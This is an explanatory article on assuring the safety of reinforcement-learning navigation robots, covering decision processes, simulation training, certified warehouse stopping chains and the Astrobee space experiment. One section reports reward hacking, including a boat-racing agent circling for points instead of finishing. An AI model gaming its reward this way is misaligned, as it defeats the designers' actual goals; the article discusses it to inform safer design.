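# Safety assurance of navigation robots trained with reinforcement learning

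## How robots learn to navigate, and what safety assurance demands

A navigation robot is a machine that moves itself from one place to another and uses its own sensors to avoid obstacles. Examples include warehouse vehicles, delivery carts, drones, crewless ships and four-legged inspection robots. For decades engineers wrote the rules of movement by hand, programming the robot to build a map, plan a path, follow it and slow down near obstacles. Since the late 2010s, research groups and some companies have replaced part of those rules with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The learned rule that turns what the robot senses into an action is called the policy.

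Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a robot is acceptably safe near people and costly equipment. The discipline is much older than machine learning, and most of its methods assume that an engineer can identify the reason a machine stopped, turned or kept going. With a learned policy, there is often no such reason, or at least none that anyone wrote down.

### A single decision

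In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies for several robots, including TurtleBot2, a round research robot 40 cm across that drives on two wheels. TurtleBot2's lidar measures distances by laser across a 270° arc. Software groups these measurements into angular sectors and keeps the shortest clearance in each, counted from the robot's outer edge. The policy network receives these clearances, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current forward and turning speeds.

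The network first divides one by each clearance, roughly speaking. If an obstacle moves from 0.4 m away to 0.2 m, the resulting number rises from 2.5 to 5, but if it moves from 4.2 m to 4.0 m, the number hardly changes. Close obstacles therefore have the most influence on the later layers. Four layers of 100 units each then reduce the list to two numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed, which a conventional low-level controller converts into wheel speeds. For example, if the network outputs 0.4 m/s forward and 0.5 radians per second to the left, on a base with wheels 23 cm apart, the left wheel must roll at about 0.34 m/s and the right at about 0.46 m/s. The robot moves for a fraction of a second, then the lidar measures the distances again and the computation repeats.

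Some of the robot's safety depends on which inputs designers give the policy and how large they allow its outputs to be. The policy in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) takes in 1,200 laser distances over a 270° arc, which leaves a 90° blind spot behind the robot. Its designers therefore limited the robot to 0.5 m/s in reverse, compared with 3.0 m/s forwards, and such limits hold whatever the network computes.

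### The decision process

The standard mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026), a training framework for drones and legged robots, defines it with five items, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the robot and its surroundings can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the robot takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

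A process is Markov if its present state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. Robots meet this condition only roughly. One laser scan does not show which way a pedestrian is walking, and a motor that is still responding to the last command will respond differently to the next. *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026) therefore treats walking over rough terrain as a *partially observable* process, in which the policy receives an observation but never the full state. Xu and colleagues supply two seconds of history to make up for some of the information missing from a single moment.

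In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write a policy as a map π: S → Dist(A) from states to probability distributions over actions. A stochastic policy draws one action from the distribution, so the same state can lead to different movements. A deterministic policy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action in each state.

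The reward function is where the designers state what they want. In *FlashNav* the robot earns 10 for arriving, loses 10 for a collision, and at every other step earns twice the distance by which it has come closer to the goal. The discounted return adds these up over a run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, E[G], which is the average return over everything random in the process. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and let the policy decide ten times a second. A reward or penalty ten seconds ahead therefore counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. A collision is a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, and the further ahead it is, the less it reduces the return.

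### Training in simulation

Robots make many errors while learning by trial and error, so nearly all of this training happens in simulation. Xu and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated robots in parallel for about 200 hours of graphics-processor time, accumulating more than 80,000 hours of experience. *FlashNav* reduces the simulated world to a flat map. On one consumer graphics card, its fastest learning method reached 100% success in training for the TurtleBot2 robot after 17 seconds on average.

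No simulator matches the real world exactly, so developers usually vary its physics and sensing from run to run to keep the policy from depending on one exact version of the world. This is called domain randomisation. Xu and colleagues first trained in clean conditions and then continued with disturbances. They added noise to the inputs, deleted 30% of detected moving obstacles at random, delayed the sensor data by up to 0.1 s and the actions by up to 0.04 s, and varied the gain of the speed controller by 40% either way. To measure the effect of each disturbance, they also tested a policy trained without any of them. Missed detections lowered its success rate by more than 5% at every level of difficulty, and each of the other disturbances lowered it by roughly 1 to 3%. All of them together lowered it by over 10%, and by over 15% among dense obstacles.

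Randomisation does not always help. The extra training raised success under disturbance from 90.5% to 94.1% for a network that takes in a short history, but lowered it from 92.9% to 77.3% for an older network that works from a single moment.

The remaining problem is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real machine. Qian and colleagues measured it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They trained a baseline policy in a simulator with a generic rule for how the robot responds to a speed command. On the real robot, in two indoor layouts of fixed obstacles, the baseline reached the goal without a collision in 4 of 20 runs and hit something in the other 16. They then recorded about 45 minutes of the real robot's responses, fitted the simulator's motion and speed feedback to the recordings, and trained a new policy,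 which succeeded in all 20 runs. The new policy also had a short history of measured speeds that the baseline lacked, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the better simulator. Even so, the baseline had learned to avoid obstacles in simulation, and it hit them on the real robot because the legs did not respond to commands as the simulator assumed.

Sensors also create a gap between simulation and reality. *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* replays real scan patterns inside the simulator to narrow it. *RangeNav* (2026) took a policy trained only in simulation and tested it, without further training, in dark scenes, construction sites and moving crowds. This was a demanding test, but such demonstrations do not measure how often the method fails.

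### Learning from examples and from reward

By 2026, many navigation policies are first trained by imitation learning and then corrected with RL, rather than starting from random behaviour. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes imitation learning as learning a task by observing or copying an expert's demonstrations. Pure imitation is weak in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in unfamiliar layouts that misjudge clearances, graze obstacles and oscillate near tight gaps.

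One method adjusts 12 million of the 174 million parameters in a pretrained network. The network generates 16 candidate paths at a time, a scoring rule rewards progress and penalises overlap with obstacles, and training makes the better-scoring paths more likely. The success rate in unseen simulated homes rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. The scoring rule uses a small map built from the current depth image, so it does not penalise a path for overlapping an obstacle hidden behind a sofa.

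NVIDIA's *How to Train a Cross-Embodiment Robot Navigation Policy with AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer recipe called COMPASS. A base policy learns from demonstrations on one type of robot. For each new robot and environment, RL then trains a "residual" policy that adds a correction to the base policy's action. Finally, data from several of these specialist policies can be used to train a single policy for many kinds of robot. This combined policy is a new network, so safety assurance cannot treat tests of the specialists as tests of it.

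### Four sources of randomness

Four different things make one run of a learned robot differ from another, and a single success percentage can mix them all together.

The most familiar source of randomness is action sampling. During training, the policy has to try different actions, so the program draws each one at random from the policy's distribution. Many teams turn sampling off after training. The *NavRL++* network outputs a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, for each direction of movement. The program draws a value from this distribution during training and uses the mean on the real robot, rescaling the value into a speed in both cases. *FlashNav* also evaluates its policies with deterministic actions.

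Switching off the sampling changes the policy. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) proves that in some decision problems, the parameters that perform best with random exploration fall short of the best deterministic policy by at least 0.28·L·√d·σ once the noise is removed. Here σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of action dimensions, and L is a constant for how steeply performance can change. The change could be dangerous if a pillar stood straight ahead and passing it on either side earned the same reward. A distribution with one peak on each side would have its mean in the middle, at the pillar. Test results for the sampled policy therefore may not hold for the deterministic one.

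Training is also random, so two runs of the same code, started from different random numbers, produce different networks. Qian and colleagues' baseline averaged 71.2% success over three training runs in a simulated benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. That average describes the training method rather than the particular network a robot uses. Wang and colleagues chose the network for their physical robots by taking the first saved one that passed 85% on a map kept out of training. This is a sensible way to choose, but a map used to pick the network is no longer an independent test of it.

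Sensor noise affects every run, even when the network is fixed. For example, a robot may start twice from the same mark on the floor, but its lidar distances differ by a centimetre, so the network computes a slightly different speed.

Safety assurance must also account for people near the robot. In the densest test of *NavRL++*, the policy succeeded in 99.8% of runs among fixed obstacles and in 84.0% when 100 moving obstacles were added. The moving obstacles were simulated objects that changed direction at random every two seconds or less. Real pedestrians react to the robot, and more runs of the same simulator would not show how. There is less evidence from tests with real people. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows one collision-free run through an exhibition venue and states that broader field studies are still needed.

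A deterministic policy removes only the first of these sources, action sampling. It always produces the same output for the same input, which helps an investigator who replays a log after an accident. But a robot in use almost never receives exactly the same input twice, and good behaviour in one situation does not guarantee good behaviour in a slightly different one. In *FlashNav*, all ten training runs for TurtleBot2 reached 100% success on the training map, but the resulting policies averaged 90.8% on a map they had not seen, even with deterministic actions.

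### Hazards, safety functions and safety cases

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a hazard as a potential source of harm and an accident as the harm that follows when nobody has controlled the hazard well enough. For a delivery robot, the hazard might be a 50 kg machine moving along a corridor where people walk, and the accident might be a broken ankle. In safety engineering, risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, and a lower speed usually reduces both.

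Engineers rely on a safety function to reduce a risk, for example by stopping a robot before contact. A typical one consists of a laser scanner, a small safety computer and a switch that cuts power to the motors when something enters a protected zone. Engineers use two scales to specify how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it doesn't act when it should. The general standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. For a function in continuous or frequent use, SIL 2 and PL d both mean a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours.

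These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut. Software does not wear out but can contain mistakes, so the standards require a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. A network that misjudges a gap fits neither category well, so standards and EU machinery law treat learned components separately.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates this low. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, a team would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation. Robot trials are far smaller. *FlashNav* reports five successes in five static trials for each robot. At the same confidence, and if the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% per run. The 20 successes reported by Qian and colleagues are compatible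 with a rate as high as 14%.

Any such figure also applies only within a particular operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which someone claims the robot is safe. Qian and colleagues ran their 20 trials indoors on artificial turf with stationary obstacles, so the results provide little evidence about how the robot would perform on a wet ramp.

A safety case is the document that connects the evidence to the safety claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) expects this document to argue step by step, from evidence, that the system is safe for one particular use in the surroundings where it will work. A test report can be part of a safety case, but the argument has to explain why those tests, in that domain, are relevant to the hazards that matter.

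### Requirements without code

The safety argument for conventional software relies on traceability. Suppose the robot is required to stop when an object comes within half a metre of its front. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the distance with 0.5, the branch that sends the stop command, and the tests for both. If the robot fails to stop, a developer can find the faulty line and correct it.

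The *NavRL++* policy has about 310,000 parameters, which is small for a neural network, but no group of them corresponds to the half-metre rule, and any stopping behaviour depends on all of them together. A reviewer can still trace requirements to the simulator, the reward function and the low-level controller, but not to specific parts of the policy, which decides where the robot goes. Retraining to fix one fault changes parameters throughout the network and may disturb behaviour that had already passed its tests.

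Bragg and Habli argue instead that established methods depend on predictable software, whereas a learning system's decisions may change from one day to the next. This applies to machines that keep learning in use. The policies in *FlashNav*, *EIDA* and *NavRL++* stop learning before deployment, so they avoid this problem but not that of the missing trail.

For some learned components, engineers can define a correct output for each input. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, turn the requirement that a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing into one that can be tested: each box the network draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This is seldom possible in navigation. Imrie and colleagues, who adapted the AMLAS process to RL, point out that it is hard to call a single action in a single state safe or unsafe, and that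 engineers have to examine the sequence. A turn towards a wall, for instance, may be the first half of a good manoeuvre around a trolley. The requirements therefore have to cover sequences of actions, and the evidence that a robot meets them is largely statistical.

### High reward is weak evidence of safety

Every RL project produces plenty of data on average reward, but there are two reasons not to offer it as evidence of safety.

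In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell the best-known case, which OpenAI researchers described in 2016. The researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward because they assumed a high score meant a well-run race. The score also counted targets along the course, which reappeared after a while. The trained boat settled in a lagoon and drove in circles, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players.

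Navigation rewards also need safeguards against reward hacking. Xu and colleagues foresaw that a drone could avoid every obstacle by flying over it, so they had to include a penalty on height. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical reward functions can be hacked to some degree, and advises developers to log measures of actual task performance separately from the reward.

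The other reason applies even when nobody has found a loophole. With *FlashNav*'s rewards of +10 for arrival and −10 for collision, and a discount factor of 0.99, a risky short route can have a higher expected return than a safe long route to the same goal. Suppose the long route takes 150 steps and is always safe, so its arrival reward is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 2.2. The short route squeezes past a doorway, takes 100 steps and ends either in arrival or in a collision at the last moment. If it never went wrong, its arrival reward would be worth about 3.7. Because each collision replaces +10 with −10, the short route keeps the higher expected return until about one run in five ends in a collision. The reward for progress, which comes sooner on the short route, increases this advantage. A policy that took the short route and crashed on every tenth run would therefore have a higher expected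 return than one that always took the long route.

A larger penalty moves the break-even point without removing it. The constrained Markov decision process handles the matter differently. It keeps safety out of the reward and counts it as a separate cost c, with a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

If the cost c is 1 for each collision and the limit d is 0.01, the best policy is the one with the highest return among those that average at most one collision per hundred runs. Training methods commonly attach a weight to the cost, raising it while the policy is over the limit and lowering it when the policy is under. Designers then have to state how many collisions they will accept, instead of guessing how many metres of progress a collision is worth. This is much closer to what a safety case has to address.

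The limit still applies to an average. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds spent in a forbidden area, and the limit is two. A policy that stays out on 99 runs and spends 200 seconds there on the hundredth meets the limit, just like one that spends two seconds there on every run. Imrie and colleagues mention formulations that deal with this case by bounding the probability of a catastrophic failure instead. Under either kind of limit, the values checked during training normally come from the simulator. If Qian and colleagues had trained their baseline under a strict collision limit, the policy could have met it in a simulator that used the same mistaken rule for how the legs respond.

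## Warehouse robots: a certified stop around a learned navigator

Engineers can avoid having to prove that a warehouse robot's learned policy is safe by building the robot so that its safety argument does not rely on the policy to avoid people. The policy chooses the route and speed, while a separate chain of certified parts monitors the floor ahead and brakes the robot when something comes too close.

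These robots carry shelves, pallets or boxes between storage and picking stations. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) is a hazard analysis of one such robot, which works around the clock in a space it shares with people. Its nominal speed is 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, at which a loaded robot can break a person's leg.

### From laser to brakes

The chain starts with a safety-rated laser scanner, usually mounted low on the front of the robot. Like an ordinary lidar, it measures distances across a horizontal plane, but it also tests itself continually and has a certified failure rate. An engineer stores a protective field in it, a flat area in front of the robot that must stay empty while the robot moves. The scanner compares its measurements with the edge of this field on every sweep. According to SICK's *Operating Instructions S300 Mini* (2022), the manual for one such scanner, a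 resolution of 70 mm is fine enough to detect people from a moving vehicle.

When something enters the field, the scanner switches off its output signals. A safety controller, a small computer that runs no navigation software, then opens two contacts and checks that both have opened. Opening either one is enough to stop the drive. Because a missing signal means "stop", a cut cable or a dead scanner also stops the robot. The brakes then bring the robot to a halt. On many vehicles, springs apply the brakes and an electric current holds them off, so a power failure also stops the robot.

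A robot needs a longer field when it moves faster, so the chain usually has several fields and switches between them according to speed. SICK tells designers to take the speed from two independently wired sources, such as two wheel encoders, and to build the switching to the same safety level as the stop. The policy's speed command can't replace these measurements, because if the policy commanded 0.5 m/s while the robot was still rolling at 1.5 m/s, the controller would select a field too short for the robot to stop in.

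### What the standards ask for

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a certification company's guide to the first edition, counts 27 safety functions in it, each with a minimum performance level (PL). Detecting people and controlling the brakes both require PL d, while controlling the parking brake requires only PL b. The older European standard, EN 1525, required the detector only to generate a signal that would enable the truck to stop. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person, so the manufacturer has to assess the whole system from detector to brakes.

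The PL d band in ISO 13849-1, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, applies to the whole chain, so the failure rates of the parts are added together. The product catalogue DirectIndustry lists a PL d scanner at 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 11 million hours. If the safety controller added 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the brake control 2 × 10⁻⁷ (illustrative values), the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, within the band. The chain must also meet the standard's conditions on architecture and self-tests. A typical PL d design has two channels so that a single welded contact cannot disable the stop.

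Even these low rates add up across a large fleet. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, runs for six million hours annually. At the worst rate PL d permits, it would have about six dangerous failures a year. Each would leave one robot unable to stop for people until a self-test or an inspection caught the fault. Someone would get hurt only if the navigator also drove at them in the meantime. A policy that avoids people well therefore lowers the real risk, even though it is not part of the certified argument.

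The US counterpart is R15.08. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 addresses the robot's manufacturer, Part 2 covers adapting robots and fleets to a particular site, and Part 3 sets out the user's duties. The 2026 edition of Part 1 repeats the 2020 text without technical changes. Part 3 is new. A3 (2026), the trade association that develops the series, published it on 23 April 2026, with an emphasis on managing changes to the robots and their surroundings. For example, a robot's protective field may become too short if its loads change.

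Safety under both standards also depends on the building and the people in it. R15.08 is mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to work near the robots. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current edition of ISO 3691-4, treats the condition of the operating zone as a significant influence on safety and gives requirements for preparing it.

### How long the field must be

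The robot travels some distance before the brakes act and some more while they slow it down. If v is its speed, t the reaction time of the whole chain and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is

S = v·t + v² / 2a

A robot that travels at v = 1.5 m/s, starts to brake after t = 0.3 s and decelerates at a = 1 m/s² covers 0.45 m before braking and 1.125 m while braking, or 1.575 m in total. These values, and the variations on them below, are illustrative. At 2.0 m/s, the top of the range in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile*, the robot would need 2.6 m to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

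The field also needs safety margins. SICK adds 100 mm for general measurement error, and another 150 mm if the chassis sits less than 120 mm above the floor, because the scanner detects a leg above the foot, which sticks out in front. A further 200 mm is needed if a retro-reflector, such as reflective tape, lies within a metre of the field's edge. The vehicle's maker supplies an additional allowance for worn brakes. If that allowance is 100 mm, a low robot away from reflectors needs a field 1.925 m long.

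| Situation (at 1.5 m/s, before margins) | Braking rate | Robot travels | Person walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 m/s² | 1.58 m | – | 1.58 m |
| Total mass up by half | 0.67 m/s² | 2.14 m | – | 2.14 m |
| Wet, slippery floor | 0.5 m/s² | 2.70 m | – | 2.70 m |
| Person approaching at 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.58 m | 2.88 m | 4.46 m |
| Wet floor and person approaching | 0.5 m/s² | 2.70 m | 5.28 m | 7.98 m |

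The effect of a heavier load depends on what limits the braking. If the brakes are the limit, the same force has to slow more mass, so the braking distance grows in proportion to the mass. If the wheels are already slipping, the extra weight increases their grip by about enough to offset the extra mass, so the braking distance depends mainly on how slippery the floor is. In its manual for an outdoor scanner, reproduced on ManualsHive, SICK tells designers to allow for water, snow or ice wherever the ground might be slippery. Indoors, designers have to make the same allowance for a leaking roof or a loading door open to the rain, or keep the robot away from them.

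A person walking towards the robot increases the required field length most. In the starting case the robot takes 1.8 s to stop, 0.3 s to react and 1.5 s to brake, during which someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.88 m. With a field of only 1.575 m, the robot would still be moving at nearly 1.3 m/s when it hit a person who kept walking, about half a second after they entered the field.

SICK's formula for vehicles counts only the vehicle's speed because it assumes that the person sees the danger and stands still. That is reasonable for a trained picker who has heard the robot coming, but it is a poor assumption about somebody walking backwards with a box. For stationary machines, the same manual assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. TÜV Rheinland notes that the scope of the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 excluded people who approach a truck or step sideways into its path. The scope in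 the 2023 final draft does not repeat that exclusion.

Lengthening every field to 4.46 m would not be practical, because the scanner detects only that the field is occupied, and the robot would stop for everyone in it, including people standing still. Slowing down works better. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.275 m before stopping, and an approaching person walks 1.28 m in that time. The total is 1.555 m, slightly less than the field needed at 1.5 m/s to protect only a stationary person.

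### What the policy can and cannot affect

The robot carries out the policy's action while the scanner field for its current speed is empty, and brakes otherwise. The scanner chain is thus a simple run-time monitor, and the stopping calculation uses the speed, the reaction time and the braking rate but none of the network's parameters. A stochastic policy may choose a different action each time it meets the same pallet, or may have learned unwanted behaviour from a flaw in its reward. Even if the policy steers straight at a person, the robot stops short of them as long as they stand still in the area the field covers.

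This is a strong result, but it depends on keeping the two systems separate. The policy must not be able to change the fields, mute the scanner (switch off its protection for a time) or delay the brakes. The fields must also cover every movement the policy can command. A robot with only a front scanner can reverse into somebody without triggering a stop, and one that turns sharply can swing a rear corner through an area outside its forward field. TÜV Rheinland points out that the 2020 edition sets no performance level for steering. The designer therefore has to give the robot fields for every speed and turn that the drive will accept, or restrict those speeds and turns in a part of the system that the policy cannot override.

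Developers can then retrain the policy and load a new version without redoing the stopping calculation, as long as the mass, speed, brakes and floor stay the same. This suits machine learning, where new versions are frequent.

The standards do not settle how to handle the hazards that remain. DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), the German listing for the next edition of ISO 3691-4, describes a draft that applies to trucks with any type of navigation but excludes hazards related to "self-evolving behaviour or logic", with artificial intelligence as its example. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a policy that stopped learning before deployment, since such a policy is artificial intelligence but no longer evolves. On either reading, a truck with a learned navigator can fall under the rules for braking and detection, but the rules do not cover what its learning might do. The public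 enquiry on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, so the text may still change.

### What the field does not cover

The protective field is flat and close to the floor. SICK limits the scan plane to 200 mm above the ground because a higher one could miss a person lying down. A low plane detects a standing person's legs but passes under a raised fork, a table top or a shelf beam at chest height. If a box on the robot sticks out 0.4 m beyond the chassis, the designer can lengthen the field by 0.4 m to protect a standing person, but the scanner still can't detect a beam level with the box.

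The scanner detects objects, and there are none beyond the edge of a loading dock, so its field appears empty just when the robot should stop. Unless the site has a barrier or the robot has a certified sensor pointed at the floor, only the learned navigator keeps the robot from driving off. The navigator then needs a separate safety argument, because the certified stop does not address this hazard.

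The calculation also largely leaves out damage to equipment. Designers choose the resolution and the performance level to protect people, and a scanner set to detect legs may miss a thin post or a dangling cable. SICK warns that protecting vehicles from collisions may require different assumptions. The policy's collision rate therefore matters a great deal to an operator whose robots work next to a million-pound sorting machine, and the evidence for it has to come from ordinary testing.

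Stopping can also do harm. A hard stop may topple a tall load, and a robot that halts across a fire exit or halfway onto a lift creates a new hazard. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) notes that interrupting a physical action midway can have its own consequences. It recommends testing for these by withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its response with an approved plan. Most warehouse robots can at least stand still. The draft of ISO 3691-4 covers only trucks that remain stable without power, which excludes legged robots that need power to balance.

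### When the robot stops too often

A policy that repeatedly triggers the protective field does not harm a stationary person, but it makes the robot inefficient. For example, a 60 m trip at 1.5 m/s takes 40 s without stops. At each protective stop, the robot brakes for 1.5 s, waits for 2 s and accelerates for 1.5 s, losing about 3.5 s compared with driving on. Three stops lengthen the trip to 50.5 s, so the robot makes 21% fewer trips per hour. The loss is far greater if a worker has to reset the robot by hand.

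Training can cause unnecessary protective stops. The protective field is both longer and wider than the robot. By SICK's formula, a low robot 0.8 m wide needs a field at least 1.3 m wide, which adds 0.25 m on each side. A policy whose simulator penalises only collisions may learn to pass a pallet with 0.1 m of clearance, which succeeds in simulation but triggers a protective stop on the real robot. Designers can add the fields to the simulator and penalise each stop, but the policy then learns to suit one set of fields and may need retraining if an engineer later lengthens them for a heavier load.

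Frequent stops also tempt staff to weaken the protection. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study by the German accident insurers' research institute, found that users often ignored the supplements in the manufacturers' instructions or misunderstood how scanners work. The study is old and did not examine whether lost time was the motive. Trimming a protective field by 0.25 m is an easy way to reduce a robot's stops, but it removes the margin that protects a foot. A poor navigation policy can therefore reduce safety indirectly, by leading staff to shrink the scanner's field.

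The most useful figure from a warehouse trial of an RL-trained policy would be protective stops per kilometre with people present. The real-robot trials of *FlashNav* and *EIDA* counted arrivals and collisions instead. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* does not provide this figure for an RL-trained policy either, because the learned component in the system it describes is a 180-million-parameter perception network that combines lidar and camera data.

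### The argument over AI perception

In the July 2026 EHS Today article *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argued that AI can improve navigation and routing, but that safety must remain separate because AI can behave unpredictably in unusual situations. Bearman is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells autonomous mobile robots, so this is also a supplier's view of how its own kind of product should work.

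A month earlier NVIDIA, the chip maker, had launched Halos for Robotics, a set of computers, software and example designs meant to bring AI into certified safety systems. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) names Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid warehouse robot, as the first company to use it. One of NVIDIA's examples is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's scanners wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it creeps or stops. NVIDIA's design mutes the scanners while cameras on the building watch for people.

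The system has four components. The first is a neural network that detects and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. The second checks whether the images resemble those the network can handle, and raises an alert if, for example, a light fails or steam covers a lens. The third combines the reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive late. The fourth is a conventional state machine, a program with a fixed list of conditions and responses, which runs on a part of the chip isolated from the AI. It mutes the forklift's scanners only when the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, and restores them when a worker walks in or the image check fails.

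NVIDIA says that this removes the tension between safety and productivity, but its announcement includes no measured rate of missed people and no throughput figures. The isolated state machine is a sound precaution against software faults, but it acts on the network's output. If the network misses a worker in a clear image, the state machine correctly follows its rules and leaves the scanners muted.

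As a rough calculation, suppose workers enter the loading area 20 times a day and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, some 80 times the highest rate that PL d allows. To get down to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the system could miss no more than about one entry in 830,000. Several cameras and repeated images of the same person would help, though less than their number suggests if they share the same network and the same blind spots. In the part of the 2020 zone table that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, a truck with its person detection muted may drive at only 0.3 m/s, even with half a metre of clearance all round, so any case for going faster near people would have to rest on the cameras.

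Certification had not reached that point when Halos was launched. TÜV Rheinland had inspected the trailer-loading example as a safety concept, which means it had assessed the design but not certified a working forklift. According to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting whether the main computer, the software and the sensor link were ready for certification. TÜV SÜD, another certification company, had certified the base software, but under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles.

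*Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) takes a position between these two. Sharif, a founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, wants zones that grow and shrink as nearby people move, around a safety core that behaves predictably even when AI perception fails. Such zones could be smaller when people are still, since the stopping distances above are 4.46 m for somebody walking towards the robot and 1.58 m for somebody standing still. But to use the shorter distance safely, the robot has to know that the person is standing still, so the safety core can be no more reliable than that measurement.

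Bearman's rule is too broad if it forbids every use of AI near a safety function. A camera network that can only slow the robot down, or stop it earlier than the scanner would, leaves the certified protection in place even when it misses something, and its false alarms only delay the robot. A network that can mute the scanner or shorten its field can remove that protection with one wrong "all clear". It therefore needs evidence as strong as that for the scanner it overrules, and NVIDIA's published account of the forklift does not yet contain such evidence.

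## A free-flying robot on the space station: switching to a trusted controller

Cutting the power stops most warehouse robots, but a robot floating in weightlessness keeps drifting after its fans stop, until the air slows it or it hits something. To stop sooner, it has to push against its direction of motion, which takes a working controller. So if the learned policy fails, a second controller has to take over.

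On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory's APIARY experiment used RL to control a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*, describe this as the first such use of RL in space, to their knowledge. The robot was Astrobee, a NASA cube about 30 cm on a side that moves with electric fans. NASA's baseline controller normally works out the forces and torques needed to reach a destination. The team replaced it with an RL policy and left the rest of the software unchanged, including the localisation software that estimates where the robot is.

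### How the team trained the policy

The policy receives the robot's linear and angular velocities and its position and orientation errors relative to the goal. It outputs three forces and three torques. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) used two layers of 64 units so that the network would fit into less than 1 MB on Astrobee's low-level computer. The network has roughly 5,400 parameters, under 2% of the number in the *NavRL++* policy.

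The reward has a positive term for closeness to the goal and a penalty for the squares of the two velocities. The position part of the closeness term is

scale × (1 − tanh(error / threshold))

where the threshold is the 0.1 m error that Astrobee's own software accepts as arrival. This term reaches its maximum at zero error, falls to 24% of it at 0.1 m, and is below 0.01% at 0.5 m. A robot that starts half a metre away therefore earns almost nothing for its first moves in the right direction.

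The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. PPO trains two networks together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value V of each state, meaning the return to expect from it. After each step, the critic's error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

or the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. A weighted sum of these errors over the following steps gives the advantage A, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted. PPO then maximises the average of

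min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε at 0.2, for example, the objective stops rising once a successful action has become 20% more likely, so a single lucky run can't change the policy much. This limit only steadies the training. It places no bound on what the finished policy may command.

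Stewart and colleagues trained in 10,000 parallel simulations, with a curriculum of 22 levels. Level 1 had a fixed goal half a metre away. Later levels varied the goal's position and orientation. They also varied the robot's 9.1 kg mass, since nobody knew whether Astrobee would be carrying a payload on the day of the flight. In tests in the same simulator, the policy they later flew came within 0.1 m and 20° of its goal in 92% of cases. A policy trained without the curriculum did so in about 10%.

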